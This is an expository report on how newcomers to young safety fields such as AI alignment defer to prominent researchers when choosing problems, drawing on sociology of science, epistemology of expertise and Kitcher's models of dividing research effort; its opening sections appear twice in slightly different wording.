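# How deference to prominent researchers shapes the choice of problems in young safety fields

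## What deference is and how it can affect the choice of research problems

Researchers have to decide what to work on before they can know whether the work will succeed, and many follow the lead of better-known colleagues. Sociologists and economists have studied these decisions for decades, mostly in established sciences. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025), a review of that literature, identifies a recurring question: whether scientists mostly pick the topics that bring the most recognition or are guided by their social surroundings and earlier work. The question matters more in a young safety field, where there are few researchers and nobody can quickly check who was right. Members of one such field, AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend), have discussed it unusually openly.

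Around 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose. When people asked him why, he would explain that the theory might show what sorts of agents are possible, and so how people could set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) wishes he had first said that he chose it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, was working on it, and because "it seems interesting and I know math". He still thinks his original explanation was true. Since all these reasons favored the same topic, it is unclear whether he would have chosen it if Yudkowsky had been working on something else.

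### The terms

Problem choice is a researcher's decision about which question or approach to work on, which is different from deciding what is true. According to *Scientific Promise* (2026), philosophers use "theory choice" to mean both accepting a theory and investing effort in it, and scientists often disagree about the investment. A researcher can sensibly spend two years on an approach that she thinks will probably fail, if success would be valuable enough. But most of the evidence about a new approach comes from working on it, so she has little evidence when she starts. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, examined such choices in biomedical chemistry and found that other scientists were more likely to ignore work that followed a risky strategy, though it also had a better chance of high impact. A newcomer who can finish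 only one or two projects before the next job application has good reason to ask someone experienced which projects to choose.

To defer is to adopt another person's view over your own, or without forming one. Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished two kinds in 2022. In epistemic deference, you adopt someone's view because you think they know better, without checking the reasons yourself. In deference to authority, you go along with someone's decision because their role entitles them to make it, whatever you believe. A doctoral student in particle physics gave an example of deference to authority in a comment on a blog essay about how academics come to their specialties. The student had no say in which particle signature to search for, but had to be ready to give a rationale for it. The student had two, a prepared technical one and a joking one, "because my advisor says so".

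The two kinds blur in practice, since a supervisor often does know better. One rough test is what happens when the relationship ends. Someone who deferred only to a supervisor's role is free to drop the topic on leaving the group, while someone who trusted the supervisor's judgement will tend to take the topic along. (Philosophers' vocabulary can confuse matters here. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, uses that phrase for the authority we ascribe to people because they stand in a good relation to truth, knowledge or understanding. Relying on such a person is epistemic deference in the sense used here.)

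Your independent impression is what you would conclude from only the reasons you have examined yourself. It can take in other people's arguments once you have examined them, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. Suppose a student thinks, from the arguments she has read, that an approach has a 20 per cent chance of working. She then learns that three researchers she respects think it is likely to work, and she moves to 50 per cent. Her independent impression is still 20 per cent. She may reasonably act on the 50 per cent estimate, but if she reports it to the next student as her own assessment, that student will count the three researchers' opinion twice.

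Ridgeway and Markus (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, define status as inequality in esteem, honour and respect. They distinguish it from wealth, which is the possession of valued resources, and from power, which comes from control over positions in organisations. A grant officer, for example, may have a lot of power over a field but little status in it, and the reverse may be true of an independent researcher with no budget. Status rests on shared beliefs about a person, so it may not match the quality of their work.

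### What resembles deference

A newcomer who follows a senior researcher into a topic may have been convinced by the argument for it rather than deferring. According to the undated note *Epistemic deference*, deferring seems to require that you do not know the "full story", meaning the reasoning behind the position and behind its rivals. Someone who does know it is an expert of sorts and does not need the authority, because they have the arguments. Most newcomers have followed part of an argument and taken the rest on trust, as Benson-Tilsen seems to have done.

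Copying a method that has worked differs from deference because the method's results are themselves evidence. It starts to become deference when the evidence that the method worked is mostly the word of its inventors. Researchers can also converge on the same problems without following any individual. According to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), research choices grow more conservative as scientists adopt a field's questions, methods and standards of evaluation, and work concentrates on problems that are already well known.

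Researchers may also choose a problem because it comes with the only job or grant on offer. In *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), the essay on which the particle physicist commented, a former physicist who now interviews scientists for a living reports that, when asked why they study what they do, they surprisingly often answer that it was available. For example, a professor happened to teach the introductory course, or an adviser had contacts at a certain laboratory. Scientists who describe an early passion tend to place it at the same career steps. These are a journalist's impressions of people who won permanent posts, with no frequencies, but they are a reason not to take a researcher's account of a choice at face value. Xiang and colleagues likewise list the mismatch between scientists' stated motives and their observed behaviour as an unsolved problem in the literature.

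Benson-Tilsen's own case shows how hard it is to separate deference from other influences. A commenter asked whether he had deferred because an organisation that Yudkowsky founded was paying him. He answered that he saw the salary as "more obligation to not defer". That may well be right, but both the salary and his admiration for Yudkowsky could have led him to defer, and he was recalling his thinking about nine years later.

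### How a prominent researcher can affect the choice

Deference shapes the choice of problems most directly when a respected person says or writes that a problem is important and others take it up. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen writes that nearly everybody has to defer at first on some questions, including what to work on to reduce existential risk.

Mentoring influences the choice of problems more slowly and less visibly. *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009), a short guide for biologists, observes that the profession seldom openly discusses how to choose problems and expects young scientists to work it out alone or by watching their teachers. A student can absorb a mentor's sense of which problems are worth studying without ever hearing it stated as a claim that could be wrong.

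Hiring moves the choice of problem earlier, to when a researcher joins a group. *Unsustainable Growth, Hyper-Competition, and Worth in Life Science Research* reports that supervisors in the life sciences generally assign doctoral topics. The students interviewed for that study described many choices, but these were choices of a group, or of one project from a short list that the group leader offered. A prominent researcher who leads a large group therefore decides the topics of many people who may never have weighed the alternatives.

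Prominent researchers also advise funders and review papers and proposals, and in these roles they can change what others work on without persuading them. An applicant whose proposal is rejected because one adviser doubted it may still believe in it but work on something else, and other researchers who hear of the rejection may not apply.

Finally, a strong researcher can deter rivals from a problem, because scientists who expect to be beaten to the solution have reason to work on something else. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) offers the closest formal treatment, a model in which scientists weigh the reward for a major discovery against the cost of setting other projects aside. In the model, publishing partial results changes who finds the problem worth working on, and can delay the solution if it deters important contributors. The model deals with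 partial results, not fame, so applying it to famous rivals is an extrapolation. If the extrapolation holds, a leader's influence will sometimes leave fewer people working on the leader's topic, and anyone who looks only for large numbers of followers will miss it.

### What makes a safety field young

I use "young safety field" to mean one with few researchers, no agreed measure of success, and a feared event that has not yet happened. These traits matter more to the definition than the field's age in years.

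## What deference is and how it can affect the choice of research problems

Researchers must choose what to work on before they can know whether the work will succeed, and many follow the lead of better-known colleagues. Sociologists and economists have studied these choices for decades, mostly in established sciences. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) reviews that literature and finds a recurring question about whether scientists mostly pick the topics that bring the greatest rewards or follow their social surroundings and the path they are already on. The question matters more in a young safety field, where few people work and nobody can quickly check who was right. Members of one such field, AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend), have discussed it unusually openly.

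Around 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose. When people asked why, he would explain that the theory might show what sorts of agents are possible, and therefore how people could set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) wishes he had first said that he was working on it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, was doing so, and because "it seems interesting and I know math". He still thinks the longer explanation was true. Since his argument, interests, skills and deference to Yudkowsky all favored the same topic, it is unclear whether he would have chosen it if Yudkowsky had been working on something else.

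### The terms

Problem choice is a researcher's decision about which question or approach to work on, and it is easily confused with deciding what is true. According to *Scientific Promise* (2026), philosophers use "theory choice" both for the theories scientists accept and for the theories in which they invest effort, and scientists often disagree about the investment. A researcher can sensibly spend two years on an approach that she thinks will probably fail, if success would be valuable enough. But most of the evidence about a new approach comes from working on it, so she has little evidence when she starts. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) examined such choices in biomedical chemistry and found that other scientists were more likely to ignore work that followed a risky strategy, though it also had a better chance of high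 impact. A newcomer who can finish one or two projects before the next job application has good reason to ask somebody experienced which problem to choose.

Deferring means adopting another person's view over your own, or without forming one. Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished two kinds in 2022. In epistemic deference, you adopt someone's view because you think they know better, without checking the reasons yourself. In deference to authority, you go along with someone's decision because their role entitles them to make it, whatever you believe. A doctoral student in particle physics described an example of deference to authority in a comment on *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), an essay by a former physicist. The student had no say in which particle signature to search for, but had to be ready to justify the search. The student joked that the rationale was "because my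 advisor says so", but also had a technical one prepared.

The two kinds blur in practice, since a supervisor often does know better. One rough test is what happens when the relationship ends. Someone who deferred only to a supervisor's role is free to drop the topic on leaving the group, while someone who trusted the supervisor's judgement will tend to take the topic along. (Philosophers' vocabulary can confuse matters here. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, uses that phrase for the authority we ascribe to people because they stand in a good relation to truth, knowledge or understanding. Relying on such a person is epistemic deference.)

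Your independent impression is what you would conclude from the reasons you have examined yourself. These can include other people's arguments, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. Suppose a student thinks, from the arguments she has read, that an approach has a 20 per cent chance of working. She then learns that three researchers she respects think it likely to work, and raises her estimate to 50 per cent. Her independent impression is still 20 per cent. She may reasonably act on the 50 per cent estimate, but if she passes it on as her own assessment, a listener who has also heard from the three researchers will count their opinion twice.

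A researcher's status is their standing in the eyes of others. Ridgeway and Markus (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, define status as inequality in esteem, honour and respect. They distinguish it from wealth, which is the possession of valued resources, and from power, which comes from control over positions in organisations. An independent researcher with no budget may therefore have more status in a field than a grant officer who has a great deal of power over it. Because status rests on shared beliefs about a person, it may not match the quality of their work.

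### What resembles deference

A newcomer who follows a senior researcher into a topic may have been convinced by the argument for it rather than deferring. According to the undated note *Epistemic deference*, deferring seems to require not knowing the "full story", meaning the reasoning behind the position and behind the rival positions. Someone who knows the full story is an expert of sorts and no longer needs to rely on the authority. Most newcomers have followed part of an argument and taken the rest on trust.

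Copying a method that has worked differs from deference because the method's results are themselves evidence. It becomes more like deference when the evidence that the method worked is mostly its inventors' own claims. Researchers can also converge on the same problems without following any individual. According to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), research choices grow more conservative as scientists adopt a field's questions, methods and standards of evaluation, and work concentrates on problems that are already well known.

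Researchers may also choose a problem because it comes with the only job or grant on offer. *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* is by a former physicist who now interviews scientists for a living and often asks them why they study what they do. Surprisingly often, they say their subject was simply what was available, because a professor happened to teach the introductory course or an adviser had contacts at a certain laboratory. These are a journalist's impressions, mostly of people who won permanent posts, and they include no frequencies. They still give reason not to take a researcher's account of a choice at face value. Xiang and colleagues likewise list the mismatch between scientists' stated motives and their observed behaviour among the gaps in the research.

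Benson-Tilsen's case shows how hard it is to tell whether someone defers out of admiration or because of pay. A commenter asked whether he had deferred because an organisation that Yudkowsky founded was paying him. He answered that he had taken the salary as "more obligation to not defer". That may well be right, but the salary and his admiration for Yudkowsky could both have encouraged him to defer, and he was recalling this about nine years later.

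### How a prominent researcher can affect the choice

Deference affects the choice of problems most directly when a respected person says or writes that a problem is important and others take it up. Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* says that people have to defer on some questions, such as what to work on to reduce existential risk, until they find time to become experts.

Mentoring influences the choice of problems more slowly and less visibly. According to *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009), scientists seldom discuss openly how to choose problems, and expect their juniors to work it out alone or by watching their teachers. A student can absorb a mentor's sense of which problems are worth working on without ever hearing it stated as a claim that could be wrong.

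Hiring moves the choice of research problem earlier, to when a researcher joins a group. In the life sciences, supervisors generally assign doctoral topics, according to *Unsustainable Growth, Hyper-Competition, and Worth in Life Science Research*. The students in that study often described making choices, but they had chosen a group, or one of the projects its leader offered. A prominent researcher who leads a large group can therefore determine the topics of many people who never considered the alternatives.

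Prominent researchers also advise funders and review papers and proposals. In these roles, they can change what others work on without changing anyone's mind. If a proposal fails because one adviser doubted it, the applicant may still believe in it but work on something else, and others who hear of the rejection may not apply.

Finally, a strong researcher can keep rivals out, since a scientist who expects to be beaten to a result has reason to work on something else. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) contains the closest formal treatment, a model in which scientists weigh the reward for a major discovery against what they would lose by setting other projects aside. In the model, sharing partial results changes which scientists find the problem worth working on, and can delay the solution if it deters important contributors. The model concerns partial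 results, so applying it to famous rivals is an extrapolation. If the extrapolation holds, a leader's influence will sometimes leave few other researchers working near the leader's topic, which a search for followers alone would miss.

### What makes a safety field young

In this report, a safety field is young when it has few researchers and no agreed measure of success, and the event its researchers fear has not yet happened. These conditions matter more than the field's age in years.

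*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* argues that scientists cannot evaluate new work until they agree on what is important, which data and methods are acceptable and what justifies a claim. Economists look for causal identification, and computer scientists compare a system's performance with that of the best existing one. Alignment researchers can measure particular behaviours, but they have no accepted test of whether a method will still work in a system far more capable than the one they tried it on. They can learn from experiments and smaller failures, but they cannot study past catastrophes the way bridge engineers study collapses.

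All this makes it hard for a newcomer to judge a problem alone. It also makes it hard to know whom to follow, because the missing results would have shown which senior researchers have good judgement. Drawing on research into many kinds of market and organisation, Lynn and Podolny (2011) conclude in *Status* that people read status as a signal of quality, especially when quality is uncertain. Newcomers to a young field are therefore likely to rely on prominent researchers when those researchers' judgement has been tested least. With so few people in the field, the person who recommends a problem may also mentor and hire researchers and advise the funder, and a handful of decisions can start or end work on a whole research direction.

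Several organisations in AI alignment recur in this history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, did much of the early mathematical work. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has long been a leading funder. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are AI companies with their own safety teams. Researchers who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic. In the MATS programme, established researchers mentor newcomers.

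For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, four said that many of its members do not think enough for themselves, and some named Yudkowsky and a few others as the people whose views spread. The interviews are weak evidence of how common deference is, because McLean chose interviewees partly for variety and seniority and partly for convenience, and nobody from MIRI was available. McLean also found more disagreement on basic questions than expected, which would be unlikely if deference were wholesale.

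### Telling influence from shared evidence

The main difficulty in studying deference is distinguishing it from researchers independently responding to the same reasons. In one of those interviews, Evan Hubinger told McLean that theoretical work was the best option when there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but that experiments had since become much better. If so, senior and junior researchers had the same reason to move to experiments at about the same time. If the senior researchers had moved a few months earlier, the junior ones would have seemed to an outsider to be following them, even though nobody had deferred.

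The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Members of a group may behave alike because each responds to what the others do, or because they have similar characteristics and surroundings, and observations of their behaviour alone fit both explanations. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), Manski compared this to watching a person and their mirror image move together. However long they watched, someone who knew nothing of optics could not tell whether the image causes the movement, the person does, or both respond to something else.

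Even knowing exactly who follows whom is not enough to separate a leader's influence from the similarity between leader and follower. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved this with a simple causal diagram in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. To apply their argument to research, suppose that people who share an unrecorded trait, such as a taste for abstract mathematics, tend to form ties, and that the trait also affects which topics they choose. If a newcomer is tied to a leader, the leader's topic last year carries information about the leader's trait, and therefore about the newcomer's trait, which affects the newcomer's topic this year. The leader's topic last year then predicts the newcomer's topic this year even if the leader has no influence. Controlling for the newcomer's own earlier topics does not solve the problem.

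The fact that newcomers attach themselves to leaders, and seldom the reverse, does not show that leaders influence them. Shalizi and Thomas tested this kind of inference in a simulation with no influence built in. They gave each simulated person a value of X between 0 and 1, and set the chance of a potential friendship at one half for identical people, falling to about 5 per cent for people at opposite ends. People's past behaviour still predicted their friends' later behaviour, and did so more strongly in one direction than in the other. This can happen when the apparent influencers differ systematically in X from the people they seem to influence, and X relates to behaviour differently in different parts of its range. Senior researchers very probably differ systematically from newcomers, so their apparent influence could well arise in the same way.

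More ordinary data can help separate a leader's influence from existing similarity. A researcher could record the tastes and training that lead people to both a mentor and a topic, but would have to record all the relevant ones. Shalizi and Thomas also describe a comparison with a third person. Here, that would be a senior researcher who is as similar to the newcomer as the leader is, but whose work the newcomer has never encountered. Any resemblance between the newcomer's topics and that researcher's must come from similarity, and if the newcomer's topics resemble the leader's more closely, the difference is presumably due to influence.

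Better evidence comes from cases in which the leader, or the leader's name, changes but the scientific evidence does not. An experimenter can show the same proposal to two groups and put a famous name on it for only one of them. A programme can assign mentors by lottery. If a leader dies or leaves the field and newcomers then choose different problems, the leader mattered. However, a death also ends the leader's mentoring, hiring and reviewing, so it cannot by itself show that people had been deferring to the leader's judgement. To test for deference, researchers could ask newcomers to write down their independent impressions and intended topics before hearing what the leader thinks, and then see who changes their answers. They could also check whether newcomers respond at once or wait when new evidence appears and the leader says nothing.

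### Three views

Some researchers think deference is useful on the whole, because newcomers know little and experienced people have already discarded many bad ideas. Others think it leads people to copy earlier choices until their own evidence no longer affects what they do (an information cascade), so the field settles on one approach before the alternatives have had a fair test. A third group thinks money, employers and how easy a given kind of work is to do influence the choice of problems more than anyone's opinion does.

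Defenders and critics of deference agree that newcomers follow senior researchers when choosing problems. They disagree about whether senior researchers' judgement is good enough to follow when feedback is weak, and about whether a policy that helps one newcomer still helps the field when most newcomers adopt it. A third group doubts that newcomers are deferring and thinks they mainly follow funding. This group would expect most researchers to keep working on the same problems if a leader changed his mind but the jobs and grants stayed where they were. Their view is hardest to separate from the other two when funders themselves defer to a leader, because the leader's opinion then influences which problems are funded.

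## The case for following senior researchers

People can want newcomers to follow senior researchers without thinking that the seniors are usually right. They can argue that newcomers lack the time to check every question, that they learn research judgement from people who already have it, that they need common problems to build on each other's work, and that somebody has to spread them across the available approaches. These arguments support different kinds of deference, and some support only a little.

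### Nobody can examine every question

Whether a project in AI safety is worth doing depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive, how developers will build it, which failures are likely and what others are already working on. No newcomer can study all of this before starting. Senior researchers have studied parts of it for years, and if their opinions are better on average, the newcomer will do better by taking some of them on trust.

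In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, written for effective altruists, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) defends a qualified version of this argument. He thinks that nobody is obliged to have an inside-view model (their own account of how something works) for everything, and that people may act on an argument without verifying each step, so long as they know which steps they have skipped. He compares this to Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician who has not yet proved a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will accept that step for now and check the rest. Similarly, someone whose case for AI safety includes the line "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" can keep believing it, but now knows what sort of information should change their mind.

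Shlegeris also argues against deferring on everything, because people who only defer never practise thinking for themselves and probably never learn the arguments that persuaded the experts. He once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would help to align powerful systems if it went as well as it possibly could, and the researcher had not really thought about it. In his experience, the people who do the best work in the field usually have a clear answer. His argument therefore allows newcomers to take many premises from senior researchers, but gives little support for deferring entirely on which problem to work on.

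Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised the main objection in a comment. Shlegeris had written that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Ngo replied that the opposite is true wherever the community is systematically wrong, and that its members will not notice because they share the mistake. Shlegeris answered that he meant "on average". That answer is fair for most questions but weaker for the choice of research problem. Almost every senior person a newcomer to AI safety can consult once decided that the field's problems were real and worth working on, so their agreement on those points partly reflects who stayed.

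A simple sum shows how much depends on whether people make their mistakes independently. Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether an approach can work. Suppose that an expert answers such questions correctly 75 per cent of the time and a novice 60 per cent. A lone novice should plainly defer. If five novices judge independently and take a vote, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

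10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The expert still does better. But a majority vote of eleven novices is about as accurate as the expert, and a majority vote of 25 is right about 85 per cent of the time. If all 25 adopt the expert's answer before voting, the vote is right only 75 per cent of the time, although each voter has become more accurate. The best policy is to count both, giving the expert's vote the weight of about 2.7 novices' votes, which is ideal for these figures. The expert and the 25 novices together are then right about 87 per cent of the time.

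The calculation overstates how reliable a majority of novices is in several ways. If they all took the same introductory course and make the same mistakes, 25 of them are no better than one. If the question is hard enough that each is right only 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 31 per cent of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure. The calculation also assumes that somebody collects the votes, which rarely happens when people choose research problems. Nobody has measured these rates in AI alignment, so a newcomer does not know whether a given senior researcher is right 75 per cent of the time or 55.

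### How a newcomer can tell whom to follow

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how someone who cannot judge a subject can reasonably trust one expert over a rival, which he calls the novice/expert problem. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the appraisals and credentials others have given them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

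Arguments are of limited help to a novice judging experts, since she cannot check most of the premises. She can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, but a practised debater can give the same impression. The experts' interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI alignment, many senior researchers work for companies that sell AI, but some of their critics depend on the same few funders, so comparing interests will not always favour one side.

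Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence about which experts to trust. A novice can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but can see whether the eclipse happens. After several correct predictions, the novice can trust the astronomer without learning astronomy, and can extend some trust to the people the astronomer trained. A young safety field lacks this kind of evidence. Its researchers do make some predictions that events will settle, such as what the next generation of models will be able to do, and a newcomer would be sensible to look these up. However, someone can forecast capabilities well and still be wrong about which alignment methods will work in much more capable systems.

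The remaining evidence, and the kind newcomers meet most often, is the agreement of other experts. Goldman warns against simply counting heads, and imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose a novice gives a claim even odds, then hears it from an expert who is right 75 per cent of the time. The expert is three times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false, so the odds become 3 to 1. A second, independent expert of the same quality raises them to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But a follower who copies the first expert would have agreed whether the claim was true or not, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many followers there are. The same holds for a follower who copies only 80 per cent of the time, if he is just as likely to copy when the expert is wrong.

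In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes this principle and argues that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is open to doubt because followers have often chosen whom to follow. If capable people who could have joined any of several groups mostly join one, their choice may be evidence about its leader, even if they later repeat whatever the leader thinks. The strength of that evidence depends on why they joined, since a group with more money also attracts people.

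Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices cannot use Goldman's criteria in the way he intended. To decide whether a consensus is independent enough to count, they would need to know how much the members of that field ought to rely on each other, and only experts know this. Levy thinks the criteria mostly help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. If so, somebody who enters alignment through one group will tend to use that group's opinions to judge all the others.

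Levy does not conclude that people should stop deferring. He points out that scientists defer all the time, and that a biologist probably dismisses whole research paradigms as dead ends because others in her field have abandoned them. She has no practical alternative. But biologists abandoned many of those paradigms after experiments produced evidence against them, whereas an alignment researcher who calls an approach a dead end is more often predicting that it will fail.

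### Newcomers learn judgement from experienced researchers

The organisers of the MATS mentoring programme defend deference as part of training. They assume that experienced researchers know things that help people do original work, that people learn much of this through close contact with them, and that newcomers left to themselves will repeat basic mistakes. For these reasons, MATS has generally not accepted participants without a mentor.

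One organiser described two ways a mentoring programme like MATS could fail. If nobody absorbs the experts' models of the problem, the field fills up with naive and overconfident opinions. MATS guards against this by selecting people partly for their ability to learn their mentors' models. But if everybody absorbs those models and defers to them, the field gets locked into its existing approaches. To prevent that, MATS has participants examine their assumptions and debate them with their peers. The organisers treat passing on knowledge as the first problem to solve, and excessive deference as a problem that the solution creates.

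A commenter went further than the organisers and asked for more mentors who do not regard deference as bad, arguing that inexperienced people who avoid deferring to experts often rely on other inexperienced people instead. This seems right, if incomplete. A newcomer who rejects a mentor's opinion still gets most of her ideas from other people, and friends who started last year are not obviously a better source.

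Mentors pass on their mistakes along with their skills, and a newcomer cannot yet tell them apart. In a field with good feedback, failed experiments would gradually expose the mistakes. In alignment, a student may learn from the same person how to design a clean experiment and which experiments matter for the safety of future systems. She can verify what she learns about design within months, but she may not be able to verify the rest at all, so the case for apprenticeship is strong for learning experimental design and much weaker for learning which experiments matter.

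It also matters whether newcomers have thought about why a mentor's topic is worth learning. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, Max Daniel was pessimistic about the work of a hypothetical researcher who studies the transparency of machine-learning systems and can say only that the topic appeared on some list of research directions. He could be more hopeful about someone who understood the wider arguments about AI risk and deliberately chose to learn as much as possible about transparency because it would help in many scenarios, even if they could not yet fully argue for its relevance. He did not expect that person to produce a research agenda within two years, but thought they might still do a lot of good over their career. Both people might have taken the topic from the same senior researcher, but the second also has their own reasons for working on it.

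### Shared problems let results accumulate

At a 1959 conference on creativity, psychologists stressed divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in different directions. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued there that science depends just as much on convergent thinking, by which researchers build up a common tradition. He called the pull between the two an "essential tension" and thought a good scientist has to be a traditionalist and an iconoclast at once.

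The argument for newcomers following senior researchers is that one researcher can build on another's result only if they broadly agree on what the problem is and what counts as progress. People acquire that agreement by working on problems the field already recognises, usually under someone who has worked on them before. Kuhn's example of a field without such agreement was the study of light before Newton, when each school began from its own foundations and able people made little cumulative progress. Agreement even helps people who later break with the tradition, because someone who knows exactly what a theory predicts is more likely to notice when it fails.

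Following senior researchers can help newcomers even if the seniors have no special insight, because it gets people working on the same problem. Any reasonable common problem might do, much as a country benefits from having everyone drive on the same side of the road, whichever side that is. Ten people who use one benchmark can compare their methods. If each invents a benchmark, they may learn less in total, even if every new benchmark is slightly better than the common one.

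But a tradition can supply the wrong tools. Daniel gives the example of squaring the circle, the ancient problem of constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians settled it about two thousand years later, using number theory that nobody would have developed by drawing more constructions. Ngo had a similar worry about how effective altruists think about the future. He was more concerned that they had not yet thought of most of the relevant concepts than that they believed false things. If the same is true of alignment, newcomers who all adopt the current problems will produce comparable results on questions that may turn out to be badly posed.

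Kuhn's argument does not establish when a field should converge, and it is most persuasive for fields whose traditions have already solved hard problems. In alignment, newcomers who study measurable misbehaviour in current systems can expect to add to existing work, but those who work on controlling far more capable systems would be agreeing on a tradition before there was much reason to trust it.

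### Somebody has to allocate effort

Even researchers who agree about which approach is best should not all work on it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines that an experiment by Lavoisier in 1787 shifts the evidence from 51 to 49 in favour of the phlogiston theory to 51 to 49 against it. If every chemist is perfectly rational, they all change sides at once. A "philosopher-monarch" in charge of chemistry would instead want some chemists to keep working on each theory while the evidence was so close.

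Suppose twenty researchers can each work on approach A, which is viable with probability 0.6, or approach B, which is independently viable with probability 0.4. If an approach is viable, n people working on it succeed with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so each extra person helps less than the one before. If all twenty work on A, the chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or 59 per cent. If twelve work on A and eight on B, A succeeds with probability 0.56 and B with probability 0.33. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (0.44 × 0.67), or 71 per cent, the highest for any split.

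| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 59% |
| 13 | 7 | 70% |
| 12 | 8 | 71% |
| 8 | 12 | 69% |
| 0 | 20 | 40% |

Suppose a coordinator, such as a research director, knows these probabilities. If the twenty researchers show epistemic deference, adopting the coordinator's beliefs and each picking the more promising approach, they all choose A and there is no variety. If they defer to the coordinator's authority instead and follow assignments, variety increases, because eight of them work on B while still thinking A is better. Assignments also protect the field against the coordinator's mistakes. A coordinator who swaps the two probabilities by mistake will assign eight people to A and twelve to B, which lowers the chance of success by only two percentage points. If everyone shares the mistaken belief and acts on it, all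 twenty work on B and the chance of success falls to 40 per cent.

Dividing the work is not always right. *The simple economics of research portfolios* makes the general case for keeping several projects active, but it makes an exception for projects with strongly increasing returns to scale. If an approach needs twenty people to make any progress, splitting them up wastes everyone's time. In Kitcher's model, too, dividing the work helps when there are many researchers, when extra people quickly improve an approach's prospects, or when the approaches are fairly similar in promise.

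Kitcher's own solution needed no coordinator. He supposed that scientists want a prize and that everyone working on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. Some will then prefer a less promising approach with fewer competitors. When a few researchers are enough to bring an approach close to its full chance of success, about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of N scientists settle on the better approach, where p₁ and p₂ are the two approaches' prospects. In the example above, the formula gives twelve researchers on A. Checking each possible switch gives thirteen, because with twelve on A and eight on B, a researcher on B could raise her chance of the prize from 4.2 to 4.4 per cent by moving to A. The selfish researchers have a 70 per cent chance of success, far higher than that of high-minded researchers who all choose the likeliest approach.

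Michael Strevens developed this into an explanation of science's priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) treats the rule as a way to distribute resources among research programmes for society's benefit. In his argument, as Romero (2017) explains it in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, a second discovery of the same thing adds nothing for society. If only the winners get credit, more scientists join the programme most likely to succeed than would if every programme earned credit according to its expected value, but some still find it worthwhile to join other programmes.

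Incentives can divide the labour this well, and so reduce newcomers' need to follow anyone, only if people can tell who has won. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Romero objects that even in experimental science, researchers get the credit before anybody has repeated the experiment. He cites scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen, who could replicate only 11 per cent of 53 landmark cancer papers, although the papers that failed had been cited about as often as the others. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, doubt that the priority rule regulates effort in this way, given how news of discoveries spreads through a scientific community. In alignment, nobody can yet verify a full solution, so credit goes largely to work that established researchers find promising. People who seek credit there have a reason to move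 towards the approach that senior researchers favour, whereas Kitcher's argument needs the pursuit of credit to spread people across different approaches.

Kitcher also found a case in which obedience to a laboratory head helps a field more than self-interest does. In his example, an approach makes slow progress until it has enough people. With n researchers, up to ten, its chance of success is its viability times 3n²/100 − 2n³/1000. Beyond ten, its chance stays at the full viability. When all twenty researchers work on approach A, each has a 3 per cent chance of the prize. Anyone who left alone for approach B would have a chance of about 1 per cent, so nobody leaves. But if the head of a five-person laboratory moves the whole group to B, each member's chance rises to 4 per cent. Two more researchers then gain by joining them, and the field's overall chance of success rises from 60 to 73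 per cent. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" can make a scientific community more flexible.

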